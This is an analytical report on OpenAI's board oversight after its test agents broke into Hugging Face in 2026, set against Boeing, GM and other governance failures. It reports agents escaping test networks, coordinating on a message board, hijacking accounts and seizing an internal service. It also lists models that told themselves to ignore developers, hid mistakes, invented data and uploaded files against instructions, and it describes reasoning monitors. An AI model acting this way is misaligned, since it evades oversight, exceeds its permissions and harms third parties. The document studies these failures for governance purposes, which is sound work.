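OpenAI's own findings support the two employees on the main point. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. It was already using this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

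Nobody has published the emails in full, so it is unclear whether the employees asked for this particular kind of monitoring or which executives replied. According to Yang Liang's Chinese summary of the Times story (2026), OpenAI staff told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make many of the everyday security decisions and that Altman is not closely involved. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but he acknowledged that it needs to improve faster.

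Having such channels is a weak answer to this complaint, because the two employees' warning evidently reached people who could have acted on it. Those people decided that the schedule mattered more. Ed Pierson had a similar experience when he asked Boeing to stop its 737 production line. As far as is known, neither company's executives were obliged to tell a director that they had turned down such a warning.

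### How OpenAI found out

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, when credentials its staff had recovered from them matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

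In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI's staff found the activity on their own network, but three days after the victim had gone public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, put the delay at about a week from the break-in.

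OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of learning it, which is much better than Boeing did after Lion Air. It brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and let them publish a 91-page analysis. But it asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. The missed warnings in May, June and early July fall outside those dates, so the only detailed account of them comes from OpenAI.

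That account is fairly candid, but the technical report and the blog post differ. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and used "should" in the blog post of the same day. But the blog post's sixteen-entry timeline omits the alert of June 27, so a director who read only that post would have missed the clearest chance OpenAI had to stop the tests.

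After the incident OpenAI stopped using the research model, paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work. It also changed the rules for stopping a test. Its most severe monitoring alerts page a responder at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The staff on call on June 27 had needed a reason to stop, but the new rule makes stopping the default, so people who are unsure what they are looking at will tend to stop.

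The rest of the new procedure is still partly a plan. OpenAI intends to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. The technical report's description of the plan does not mention telling the SSC, though OpenAI says the committee has reviewed the repairs as a whole.

### When did the directors know?

The earliest known sign that the SSC had heard about the incident is OpenAI's July 21 statement that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. No known public document gives the date when anyone first told the SSC, or either board, about the break-in or any of the signs before it. OpenAI's technical report mentions that teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the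 response, but describes the SSC's role only in general terms.

The lack of a public account doesn't prove that the directors were uninformed, because companies rarely publish what they tell their boards. Someone may have phoned Kolter on July 20, or put the June alert in a briefing paper, without outsiders being able to know. The Boeing shareholders could search board agendas and minutes for gaps, but nobody has published OpenAI's.

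If the leaders of incident response did not grasp in early July that the agents were communicating, they can't have explained it to the SSC before then. A director could have learned of it earlier only from someone further down, such as a member of the team that saw the agents in May, and there is no sign that any of them had a route to the committee. Based on what OpenAI has disclosed, the SSC most likely first heard of the problem after July 19, but this is an inference about a chain of managers, and a single email could disprove it.

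The silence also leaves outsiders unable to judge the committee. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by mid-September, and OpenAI didn't respond when TechCrunch asked for his view of the company's approach to safety, according to Syzov. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, so the record may improve.

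### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On September 9 the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the SSC. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied how to tell whether a model might threaten the people who built it.

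Christiano (2026) gave his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then improve very fast. Companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which he said could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this worry was more than theoretical. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates.

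Christiano did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members took the problem. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

Theranos also added a director with the right experience, but only after its scandal broke, when the company had just a few months of testing left. Christiano's position is better because OpenAI is still developing new models and he has a committee with real powers. He seems much more likely than most directors to ask which tests are running without monitoring. Whether he gets a true answer still depends on what the people he asks have heard from their own staff.

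Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, it is hard to say whether the SSC has done well or badly.

### Six more incidents and a timetable for disclosure

A week later OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, described them:

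- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
- Models in training concealed mistakes and invented missing data.
- A model looked for other people's exposed access keys, and made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
- Models twice uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises swapped requests and answers on a message board.
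- Agents working together put a workbook on a public site after being told to use only local files.

None of these cases was as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, but some of the behaviour was similar, and part of it came months earlier. Reuters reported the next day that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). OpenAI had listed some activity of this kind in its August report and found no evidence connecting it to the July break-in. Someone who had seen all these cases together in June might have taken the late-May sighting more seriously.

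OpenAI announced a new procedure when it disclosed the incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then triage. OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, which will usually involve other companies, will take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, pointed out that no industry-wide standard requires any of this. Chen attributed the incidents both to models improving faster than expected and to things OpenAI could do better.

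A short public deadline gives directors a source of information that managers can't hold back for long. At Wells Fargo, committee members waited more than a year for a figure that internal investigators already had. The weakness is that the deadlines depend on which track a case is on, and a case that staff judge not worth disclosing has no deadline.

An employee who disagrees with such a decision can take it to senior leadership. The two employees who wrote about monitoring had already done so. As Fried and Sabin describe it, the procedure includes no further step for taking the disagreement to the SSC.

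### Three dismissals and a resignation

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. OpenAI and the three agree on very little about why they were dismissed.

OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

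Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished doing so. All three deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model.

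Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential material or the former employees' private affairs. Even by Wang's account, she had access to the mailbox, so the disagreement may be about whether she used it, and what for. But whoever is right, the company's refusal to be specific means that employees can't be sure they aren't doing whatever the three did wrong. Their safest response is to talk less to outside evaluators and to each other.

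The three made that argument in a letter that they published on October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body called the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked for clear rules on raising concerns and working with outside organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to restrict METR's access. (OpenAI has since included METR among the outside evaluators it is bringing into the company.)

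This letter is the only warning from 2026 publicly known to have gone straight to the directors who oversee safety. Its writers had already lost their jobs, much as Pierson had already left Boeing when he wrote to its board. The letter was about how people who raise concerns are treated. There is no sign that any of the earlier concerns, about monitoring or about the agents in May, went directly to those directors in time to prevent anything.

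By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. In an essay about his decision, he called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). His criticism carries some weight because his job presumably required him to find out from many teams what their tests had shown. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

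## Whether Delaware oversight law reaches OpenAI's directors

An investor in OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company, could probably sue its directors as shareholders sued Boeing's. The suit would be harder to win, mainly because OpenAI has a safety committee and Boeing had none. That committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders, so enforcing the duties of the Foundation's directors falls mostly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

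### Who could sue

The Foundation is a charity, and its beneficiaries (in principle, all of humanity) can't normally sue its directors. State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general has authority because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, as the office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out.

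Both attorneys general can decline to act. In April 2025 California's office refused to join a suit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder of the company, because it did not see how the suit served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Both are also elected. Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new political group linked to the AI industry had paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for Delaware's post.

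OpenAI Group's shareholders include Microsoft, other investors and staff. In Delaware, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit only if they owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong and still own them. Microsoft and the large funds have valuable relationships with OpenAI to protect, so a former employee who holds shares seems a more likely plaintiff. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share offering in June (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). An offering would create many more potential plaintiffs, but someone who first bought shares in 2027 couldn't bring a derivative suit over the events of 2026.

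Investors in the Group can sue the Group's directors. They probably cannot sue Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or Paul Christiano, the committee's other AI specialist, because both sit only on the Foundation's board.

### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company work for the shareholders' long-term financial benefit. In a public benefit corporation, they must balance that against the interests of people the company materially affects and against its stated public purpose.

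Delaware's statute makes this balancing duty hard to enforce. It gives the people affected no right to sue. A balancing decision by informed directors without a conflict of interest stands unless nobody of sound judgement would have approved it. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, puts the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If that stake is still about 26% of the Group, 2% would be worth about $15 billion. Once a company lists its shares, the requirement becomes 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so a public offering would make these suits far easier to bring.

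A claim that directors failed in their duty of oversight probably avoids the 2% rule, because it rests on disloyalty and not on how they balanced competing interests.

### What the 2025 agreements add

Under the memorandum with California, OpenAI Group's charter must require its board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware obtained a matching commitment. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treated this requirement as the most important of the 20 concessions the two states won.

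Suppose monitoring every test would delay a launch by a month and cost $500 million in sales. Directors of an ordinary company could weigh the lost sales against the risk, as long as they stayed within the law. OpenAI's corporate charter bars its directors from considering the lost sales, and if they knowingly did so, a court might well call it bad faith.

The rule is hard to enforce because the mission is so broad. A director could argue that a quick launch serves humanity because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. To rebut that, a plaintiff would need evidence such as minutes showing that directors discussed revenue, which may be hard to find because lawyers usually review minutes.

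The memorandum has other provisions on oversight:

- The SSC gets "an effective approval right", by contract, over the Group's actions on safety and security. That favours the accounts in which the committee must approve releases, though OpenAI has not published the contract.
- The Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree.
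- Senior managers must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The clause does not mention the SSC, and no clause specifically requires OpenAI to report safety incidents.
- A court in San Francisco settles disputes.

The Delaware Department of Justice also gave OpenAI a year to have two Foundation directors who don't serve on the Group's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Christiano became the second about seven weeks before the deadline.

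In September, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance point by point. It rated the mission-only rule "potentially noncompliant", citing the break-in at Hugging Face, and found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. It had only public information, so its rating on the mission-only rule is closer to a suspicion than a finding. The staffing point matters more for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because without dedicated staff the committee depends on the managers it oversees.

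### A safety committee on the other board

An investor would have to show that the company lost money. Damage to Hugging Face doesn't count by itself, but a fine or a settlement would. California sued OpenAI in November and is seeking civil penalties, so a victory for the state would give investors a measurable loss.

Then they would have to prove bad faith, either because the board had no system for overseeing safety or because it ignored a red flag. The first would be very hard to show. In the SolarWinds case, one committee briefing on cybersecurity was enough to defeat the claim, and the SSC has done much more. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review.

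The investor's best reply is that the SSC is not a committee of the Group's board. The memorandum requires that board to have committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, and Boeing's board had similar committees before the crashes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, testified that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The investor could ask what the Group's board had set up to check that the Group was doing so.

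A judge would probably not be persuaded. Most of the Group's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, and the Group has agreed by contract to let the SSC approve its safety decisions. A fairer argument is that the SSC concentrated on releases while the danger was in testing. But that describes a flawed oversight system, and General Motors' shareholders lost with a similar argument.

### What SB 53 and the EU AI Act require

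Delaware judges are more willing to blame directors for tolerating lawbreaking than for misjudging a business risk. Blue Bell and Boeing operated under detailed safety rules, but AI companies had almost none until recently.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the largest developers of advanced models. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and follow it;
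- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

The last requirement, set by statute, is a system for reporting problems to the board. No statute required Boeing's directors to provide one. If a member of the team that saw agents misbehaving in May had filed a report through this system, the directors should have received it by the end of the summer. The system doesn't help when staff see a problem but don't think it is serious enough to report.

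SB 53 also leaves open whether the July break-in counts as an incident. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for a company of OpenAI's size.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. The more detailed voluntary code of practice says a company should make someone, such as a board committee, responsible for overseeing these risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's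 agents got out at that stage.

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with both sets of rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. The new framework says OpenAI "may" seek outside input on tests, whereas the older one commits the company to working with third parties. The new framework also largely covers models that OpenAI has released. The penalties apply to the newer document. A law that makes companies keep their published promises gives them a reason to promise less. Directors also face less legal danger for letting a company break an unenforceable promise than for letting it break the law.

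### If directors hear three months late

Suppose an AI company has OpenAI's structure, with a safety committee that meets every month. On March 1, staff find that agents in a test have left the test network and copied a supplier's passwords. They log it as a network fault, close the hole and restart the tests. The committee meets in March, April and May and hears nothing about the incident. On June 1, the head of security tells the directors of both companies. On June 25, agents in another test get out the same way and shut down a payments firm for two days, and the AI company pays $300 million to settle. A former employee who has held shares for years sues.

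| What a court would ask | Answer that favours the directors | Answer that favours the shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Did the board try to monitor this risk? | A written rule told staff to report any escape from a test | Every agenda was about releases, and no rule covered tests |
| What had directors heard before June 1? | Nothing | A paper in March mentioned agents "outside expected network limits" |
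| What did they learn on June 1? | Staff had found one fault and repaired it | Tests were still running without monitoring |
| What did they do in the next 24 days? | They stopped the tests until outside engineers had checked the repair | They thanked the head of security and put it on July's agenda |
| Did they know of any illegality? | Lawyers advised that the company didn't have to report the incident to the state | Lawyers told them the deadline had passed, and they still didn't report it |

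The directors would very likely defeat a claim covering the three months before June 1. The delay is good evidence that the reporting system was poor, but a poor system doesn't establish bad faith, and the directors couldn't have consciously ignored a warning they hadn't received. Their defense would be stronger still if staff broke a written rule.

OpenAI's directors face more legal risk for the 24 days after June 1. The warning was specific and the second escape used the same method, so the shareholder can link what the directors knew to what the company lost. A sensible response that failed would probably still protect them. Waiting for July's meeting might not, especially if they also knew that the company was breaking a reporting law. The mission-only rule also makes it matter why they let the tests continue, a question Boeing's directors never faced. The shareholder has a much better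 case if a launch date appears in the minutes.

An attorney general could avoid most of this by suing the company under consumer law, without proving what any director knew.

The SSC probably heard nothing until after the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, a suit over the break-in itself would resemble the weak part of the hypothetical case. A suit over a similar incident now would be different, because the directors have had a very public warning.

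### Lawyers and scholars on AI companies' boards

Soon after Sam Altman's dismissal and return, lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and governance scholar Charles Elson applied oversight law to OpenAI in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*. They wrote that the law would likely expect boards to oversee AI risks, and they saw a need for an internal system, based on the McDonald's ruling, for executives to report on AI safety.

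Such a system might have helped with the warning that two employees emailed to executives in 2026. The duty in *McDonald's* covers officers, and those executives had the information. The system would have done less about the June alert, because there is no sign that the on-call staff who handled it told an officer. Executives who reject a warning can also say that they considered it and dealt with it, and without their emails it is hard to tell whether they acted in bad faith.

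Fan and Nguyen evidently doubt that current law is enough. They want legislators to amend corporate law to require AI start-ups to have board safety committees. OpenAI already has one, so the main effect there would be to stop the company from abolishing it. The proposal would matter more at companies without one, though a mandatory committee can still spend its time reviewing the wrong documents.

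Investors have begun to sue the directors of AI companies, but not over dangers that no statute yet forbids. Former shareholders of the chip maker Groq object to the price and process of a deal with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. The closest parallel to a Boeing suit is a derivative suit against the board of Google's parent company, described in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. It concerns copyright and biometric data, which established laws already cover. That choice is consistent with the doubt about whether oversight law can deal with dangers that are not yet illegal.

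### Suits and inquiries as of early December 2026

No shareholder is publicly known to have sued OpenAI's directors over safety. Florida's attorney general has sued Altman, who is a director, but his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the case as being about deceptive marketing and harm to users, not about how the board did its job.

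The most important suit so far is California's, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16 against the Foundation and the Group under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names no individual director, though it leaves space for a hundred unnamed defendants. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem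 every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI's response to the incident has been extensive and transparent.

Other authorities and groups are also pursuing the company:

- Delaware's Department of Justice has served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, a year after approving its restructuring, as Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on November 2.
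- The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly about to step up a probe of OpenAI and other developers at the start of October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.
- Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman in September with questions about the break-in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.
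- Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI and four rivals in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders and not damages. One of its lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also signed Not For Private Gain's compliance review, which is a reason to read that review as advocacy.

Alabama's August subpoena may be the most likely to reveal when the directors learned of the problem. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and board members, and The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* concluded that the subpoena therefore covers the board's own records.

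## Which failures and reforms carry over to OpenAI

Alabama's subpoena may eventually show what OpenAI's directors knew and when. Until then, the older cases suggest where to look.

| Company | Main failure | Who had the missing information | How the directors found out | Does OpenAI share the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Directors admired the founder and didn't ask | Laboratory staff | A newspaper article | No |
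| Boeing before the crashes | Nothing brought aircraft safety to the board regularly | Engineers and test pilots | A fatal crash, then an optional phone call | Partly |
| General Motors | Engineers classed a fatal defect as an inconvenience | Engineers and in-house lawyers | The managers' decision to recall the cars | Yes |
| Wells Fargo | Managers gave directors a figure that understated the problem | Internal investigators | A settlement with regulators | Unknown |

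The Theranos comparison has been published before. In *OpenAI storm*, a newspaper column about Sam Altman's dismissal and return in 2023, Ram Mohan listed Theranos among companies whose boards had deferred to a star chief executive. The comparisons with Boeing, GM and Wells Fargo are new to this report, so they have received less criticism and deserve more suspicion.

### A star chief executive, but a board that asks

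Ram Mohan argues that boards usually avoid challenging star executives, who often owe their results to excessive risk or outright fraud. Altman is such a star, but Ram Mohan credits the four directors who dismissed him with "courage uncommon in the boardroom". Theranos's board, which included George Shultz, has earned no such praise. The SSC has since asked for models to be delayed and for more data. Altman also lacks the supervoting shares that let Elizabeth Holmes outvote all other shareholders.

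OpenAI has also gained the kind of expertise that critics wanted at Theranos. Just after Altman's return, two board advisers told MacLellan (2023), for *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, that the three-person board was too small and needed people who understood AI, law and cybersecurity. The board has since grown and added all three. (One of the advisers also wanted the board to declare "unequivocal support" for Altman, which is odd advice to people whose job is to judge him.)

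So the Theranos failure does not carry over to OpenAI, at least on releases. That conclusion will have to change if it turns out that directors heard about the escaping agents in June and asked no questions.

### The Boeing of 2023

OpenAI resembles Boeing just before the door plug blew out more than Boeing before the crashes. By 2023 Boeing had a safety committee, a reporting portal and directors with relevant experience. But its problem with unrecorded parts removals persisted because nobody established whether the repeated fixes had worked.

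The SSC also existed and did real work, mostly on releases. OpenAI's release process can stop a product. In early October the company shelved the launch of its Astra model after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). But the break-in at Hugging Face came out of testing. OpenAI already has a board safety committee, the obvious reform to draw from the first Boeing case, and that committee needs to see more of what happens before a release.

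### A better label, and then more delay

GM's failure is the closest match to OpenAI's. Staff at both companies saw the dangerous behaviour and classified it in a way that made it look routine, though OpenAI's mistake lasted only weeks.

OpenAI has since found a better label, one that would have been useful to the people on call in June. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early October the company had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

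But GM took another twenty months to recall its cars after some employees knew they had a safety defect, so correctly labeling a problem doesn't guarantee a quick response. Nolan describes a similar lag at OpenAI, whose agents hijacked a German wiki. The company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers did. Those who knew may still have told the directors promptly, but outsiders can't tell.

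### Staff who are afraid to report

The table has no separate row for fear of retaliation because it appeared at more than one company. Holmes fired the two managers who had warned her board, and Boeing employees told the FAA's expert panel that they feared retaliation.

OpenAI's written protections are good by the industry's standards. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety concerns as well as misconduct, and tells staff to report even if they aren't sure something counts. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may go to government agencies, and OpenAI has run an anonymous telephone line since April 2024. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a frontier AI company. (It also disclosed that it had discussed an earlier version with OpenAI's leadership.)

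OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, though. Boeing had a confidential portal too, but employees doubted that it was confidential.

The three dismissals in the autumn exposed another gap. In comments quoted by Nolan, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, explained that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not people who go to the press or a private safety group. Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't protect them, but hadn't formed a view on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

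An employee who reads this correctly will see that they are protected if they tell management or the state. Telling a director presumably counts as reporting internally, but few people would risk their career without being sure. The number of employees who are afraid is unknown, because the claim that they are comes mainly from people OpenAI dismissed. The interviews at Boeing were subject to the same uncertainty, and the complaints there turned out to deserve attention.

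### Forty-six days

The older failures unfolded more slowly than OpenAI's. Boeing's board had 132 days between the two crashes, long enough for two regular meetings, and GM's engineers had about a decade to act. At OpenAI, 46 days passed between the first known sighting of agents on the internet and the start of the break-in.

If a board meets every 91 days and a problem arises on a random day, directors who hear about it at the next meeting will wait about 45 days on average. OpenAI's team saw the agents around May 26, 2026. A 45-day wait from that date would have ended on July 10, the day before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

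Companies can also require staff to notify directors between meetings. The table shows how two such rules would have applied to each of the three signs OpenAI has described. The last column gives the chance that a quarterly meeting would have fallen between the sign and the break-in, calculated as the number of days between them divided by 91.

| Sign | Notice within 24 hours | Notice within seven days | Chance of a quarterly meeting in time |
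|---|---|---|---|
| May 26: agents on the internet | May 27, 45 days before the break-in | June 2, 39 days before | 51% |
| June 27: alert traced to the message board | June 28, 13 days before | July 4, seven days before | 15% |
| July 5: agents found to control an internal service | July 6, five days before | July 12, a day too late | 7% |

A committee that met every 30 days would certainly have met after the May sighting, but would have had only a 47% chance of meeting after the June alert and a 20% chance after the July discovery.

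The choice between a one-day and a seven-day deadline matters little for the May sighting but a great deal for July 5. Under a 24-hour rule, directors would have heard by July 6, the day before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, when they only had to postpone the restart.

None of these rules takes effect until someone notices a problem. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the earlier events from a conference talk by OpenAI. An agent discovered on May 8 that it could write files to the internal service, and others began leaving messages there over the following days, more than two weeks before the May sighting. Agents took control of the service on June 26, nine days before responders found out. Better monitoring, but not faster notice to directors, could have shortened those gaps.

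Notifying the board might also have changed nothing. The sign in May was ambiguous, and a director who heard about it might not have acted. A message on July 6 reading "agents took over one of our services, and tests resume tomorrow" would have been much harder to ignore, so the latest warning was probably the most useful, even though it left the least time to act.

Once the tests resumed, events moved too fast for any board to intervene. The agents were back on the internet within about a day and inside Hugging Face's systems three days after that. Only software or the people running the test could have stopped them. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts suits that situation far better than calling Zico Kolter. Directors can approve such a rule in advance and ask every month how often staff used it and overrode it.

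### What each reform needs

Written escalation thresholds need to describe what happened, so that nobody has to judge how serious it was before reporting it. GM's engineers had to decide whether a stall was a safety defect, and they decided wrongly. A rule to report any fault that cuts power while the car is moving would have spared them the decision. OpenAI's equivalent could be a rule to tell the SSC within 24 hours if an agent reaches any system that its test didn't include. All three signs in the table would have met that threshold.

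Short rules produce false alarms, and staff will want exceptions, which can make the rules too long to follow. Boeing's instruction on removal records ended up more than 50 pages long, and workers couldn't follow it. OpenAI would also have to revise its thresholds whenever models start doing something new, which currently happens often.

A safety officer or internal audit team has to report to the committee and not only to managers. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed that developers of the most advanced models set up an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and answers to the board. The auditors would check whether the company's risk controls work and would give directors a more accurate picture of the danger. Employees could also take concerns to them.

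The proposal is sensible, but the earlier cases show how it can fall short. Wells Fargo's auditors approved of the bank's checks on sales, and Boeing's auditors kept finding unauthorised removals without ending them. So the auditors need to test results, such as whether the agents stayed within their limits, and somebody has to act when the same finding comes back. At OpenAI, they would also need the technical skill to interpret a training run and permission to look at tests in progress. Auditors following an annual plan would have missed the whole affair. The committee should set the auditors' pay.

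Protected access to the board helps staff only if a director answers them. Ed Pierson contacted every member of Boeing's board on his own and got no reply. The access also needs to be faster than the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires. A private address that goes straight to the SSC would cost almost nothing, but employees would use it only if they believed that OpenAI couldn't punish them for it. After the dismissals, they would probably trust a written promise from Kolter or Paul Christiano more than one from the legal department.

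Contractors also need a route to the board. OpenAI's policy asks them to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. That may be reasonable for an expenses dispute, but it adds another manager between a safety warning and the board.

Full-time staff would make the other reforms practical, because the SSC's members have other jobs. Two or three people with technical training could read the incident log every morning, sit in on meetings about whether to restart a test, and answer employees' messages. California's memorandum already entitles the Foundation to reasonable staff and resources. For this to work, the SSC would have to hire the staff itself, set their pay, and get them the same access to systems as OpenAI's own safety teams. If they were borrowed from management or hoped for a job there, the SSC would again be relying on people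 with a reason to please management.

Besides the drawbacks Davis conceded, such staff could become too close to the people they watch. These drawbacks are real, but they seem small compared with having directors learn from another company that an agent had escaped and attacked it.

### Assessors on two sets of terms

Embedded assessors are the newest of these reforms. In October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced that it had begun giving the nonprofit METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

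Syzov's Ukrainian report on the arrangement (2026) details Anthropic's terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the fullest accounts of OpenAI's arrangement.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR, October | OpenAI's terms, November |
|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, with access meant to continue | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: a six-week pilot |
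| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and records. OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
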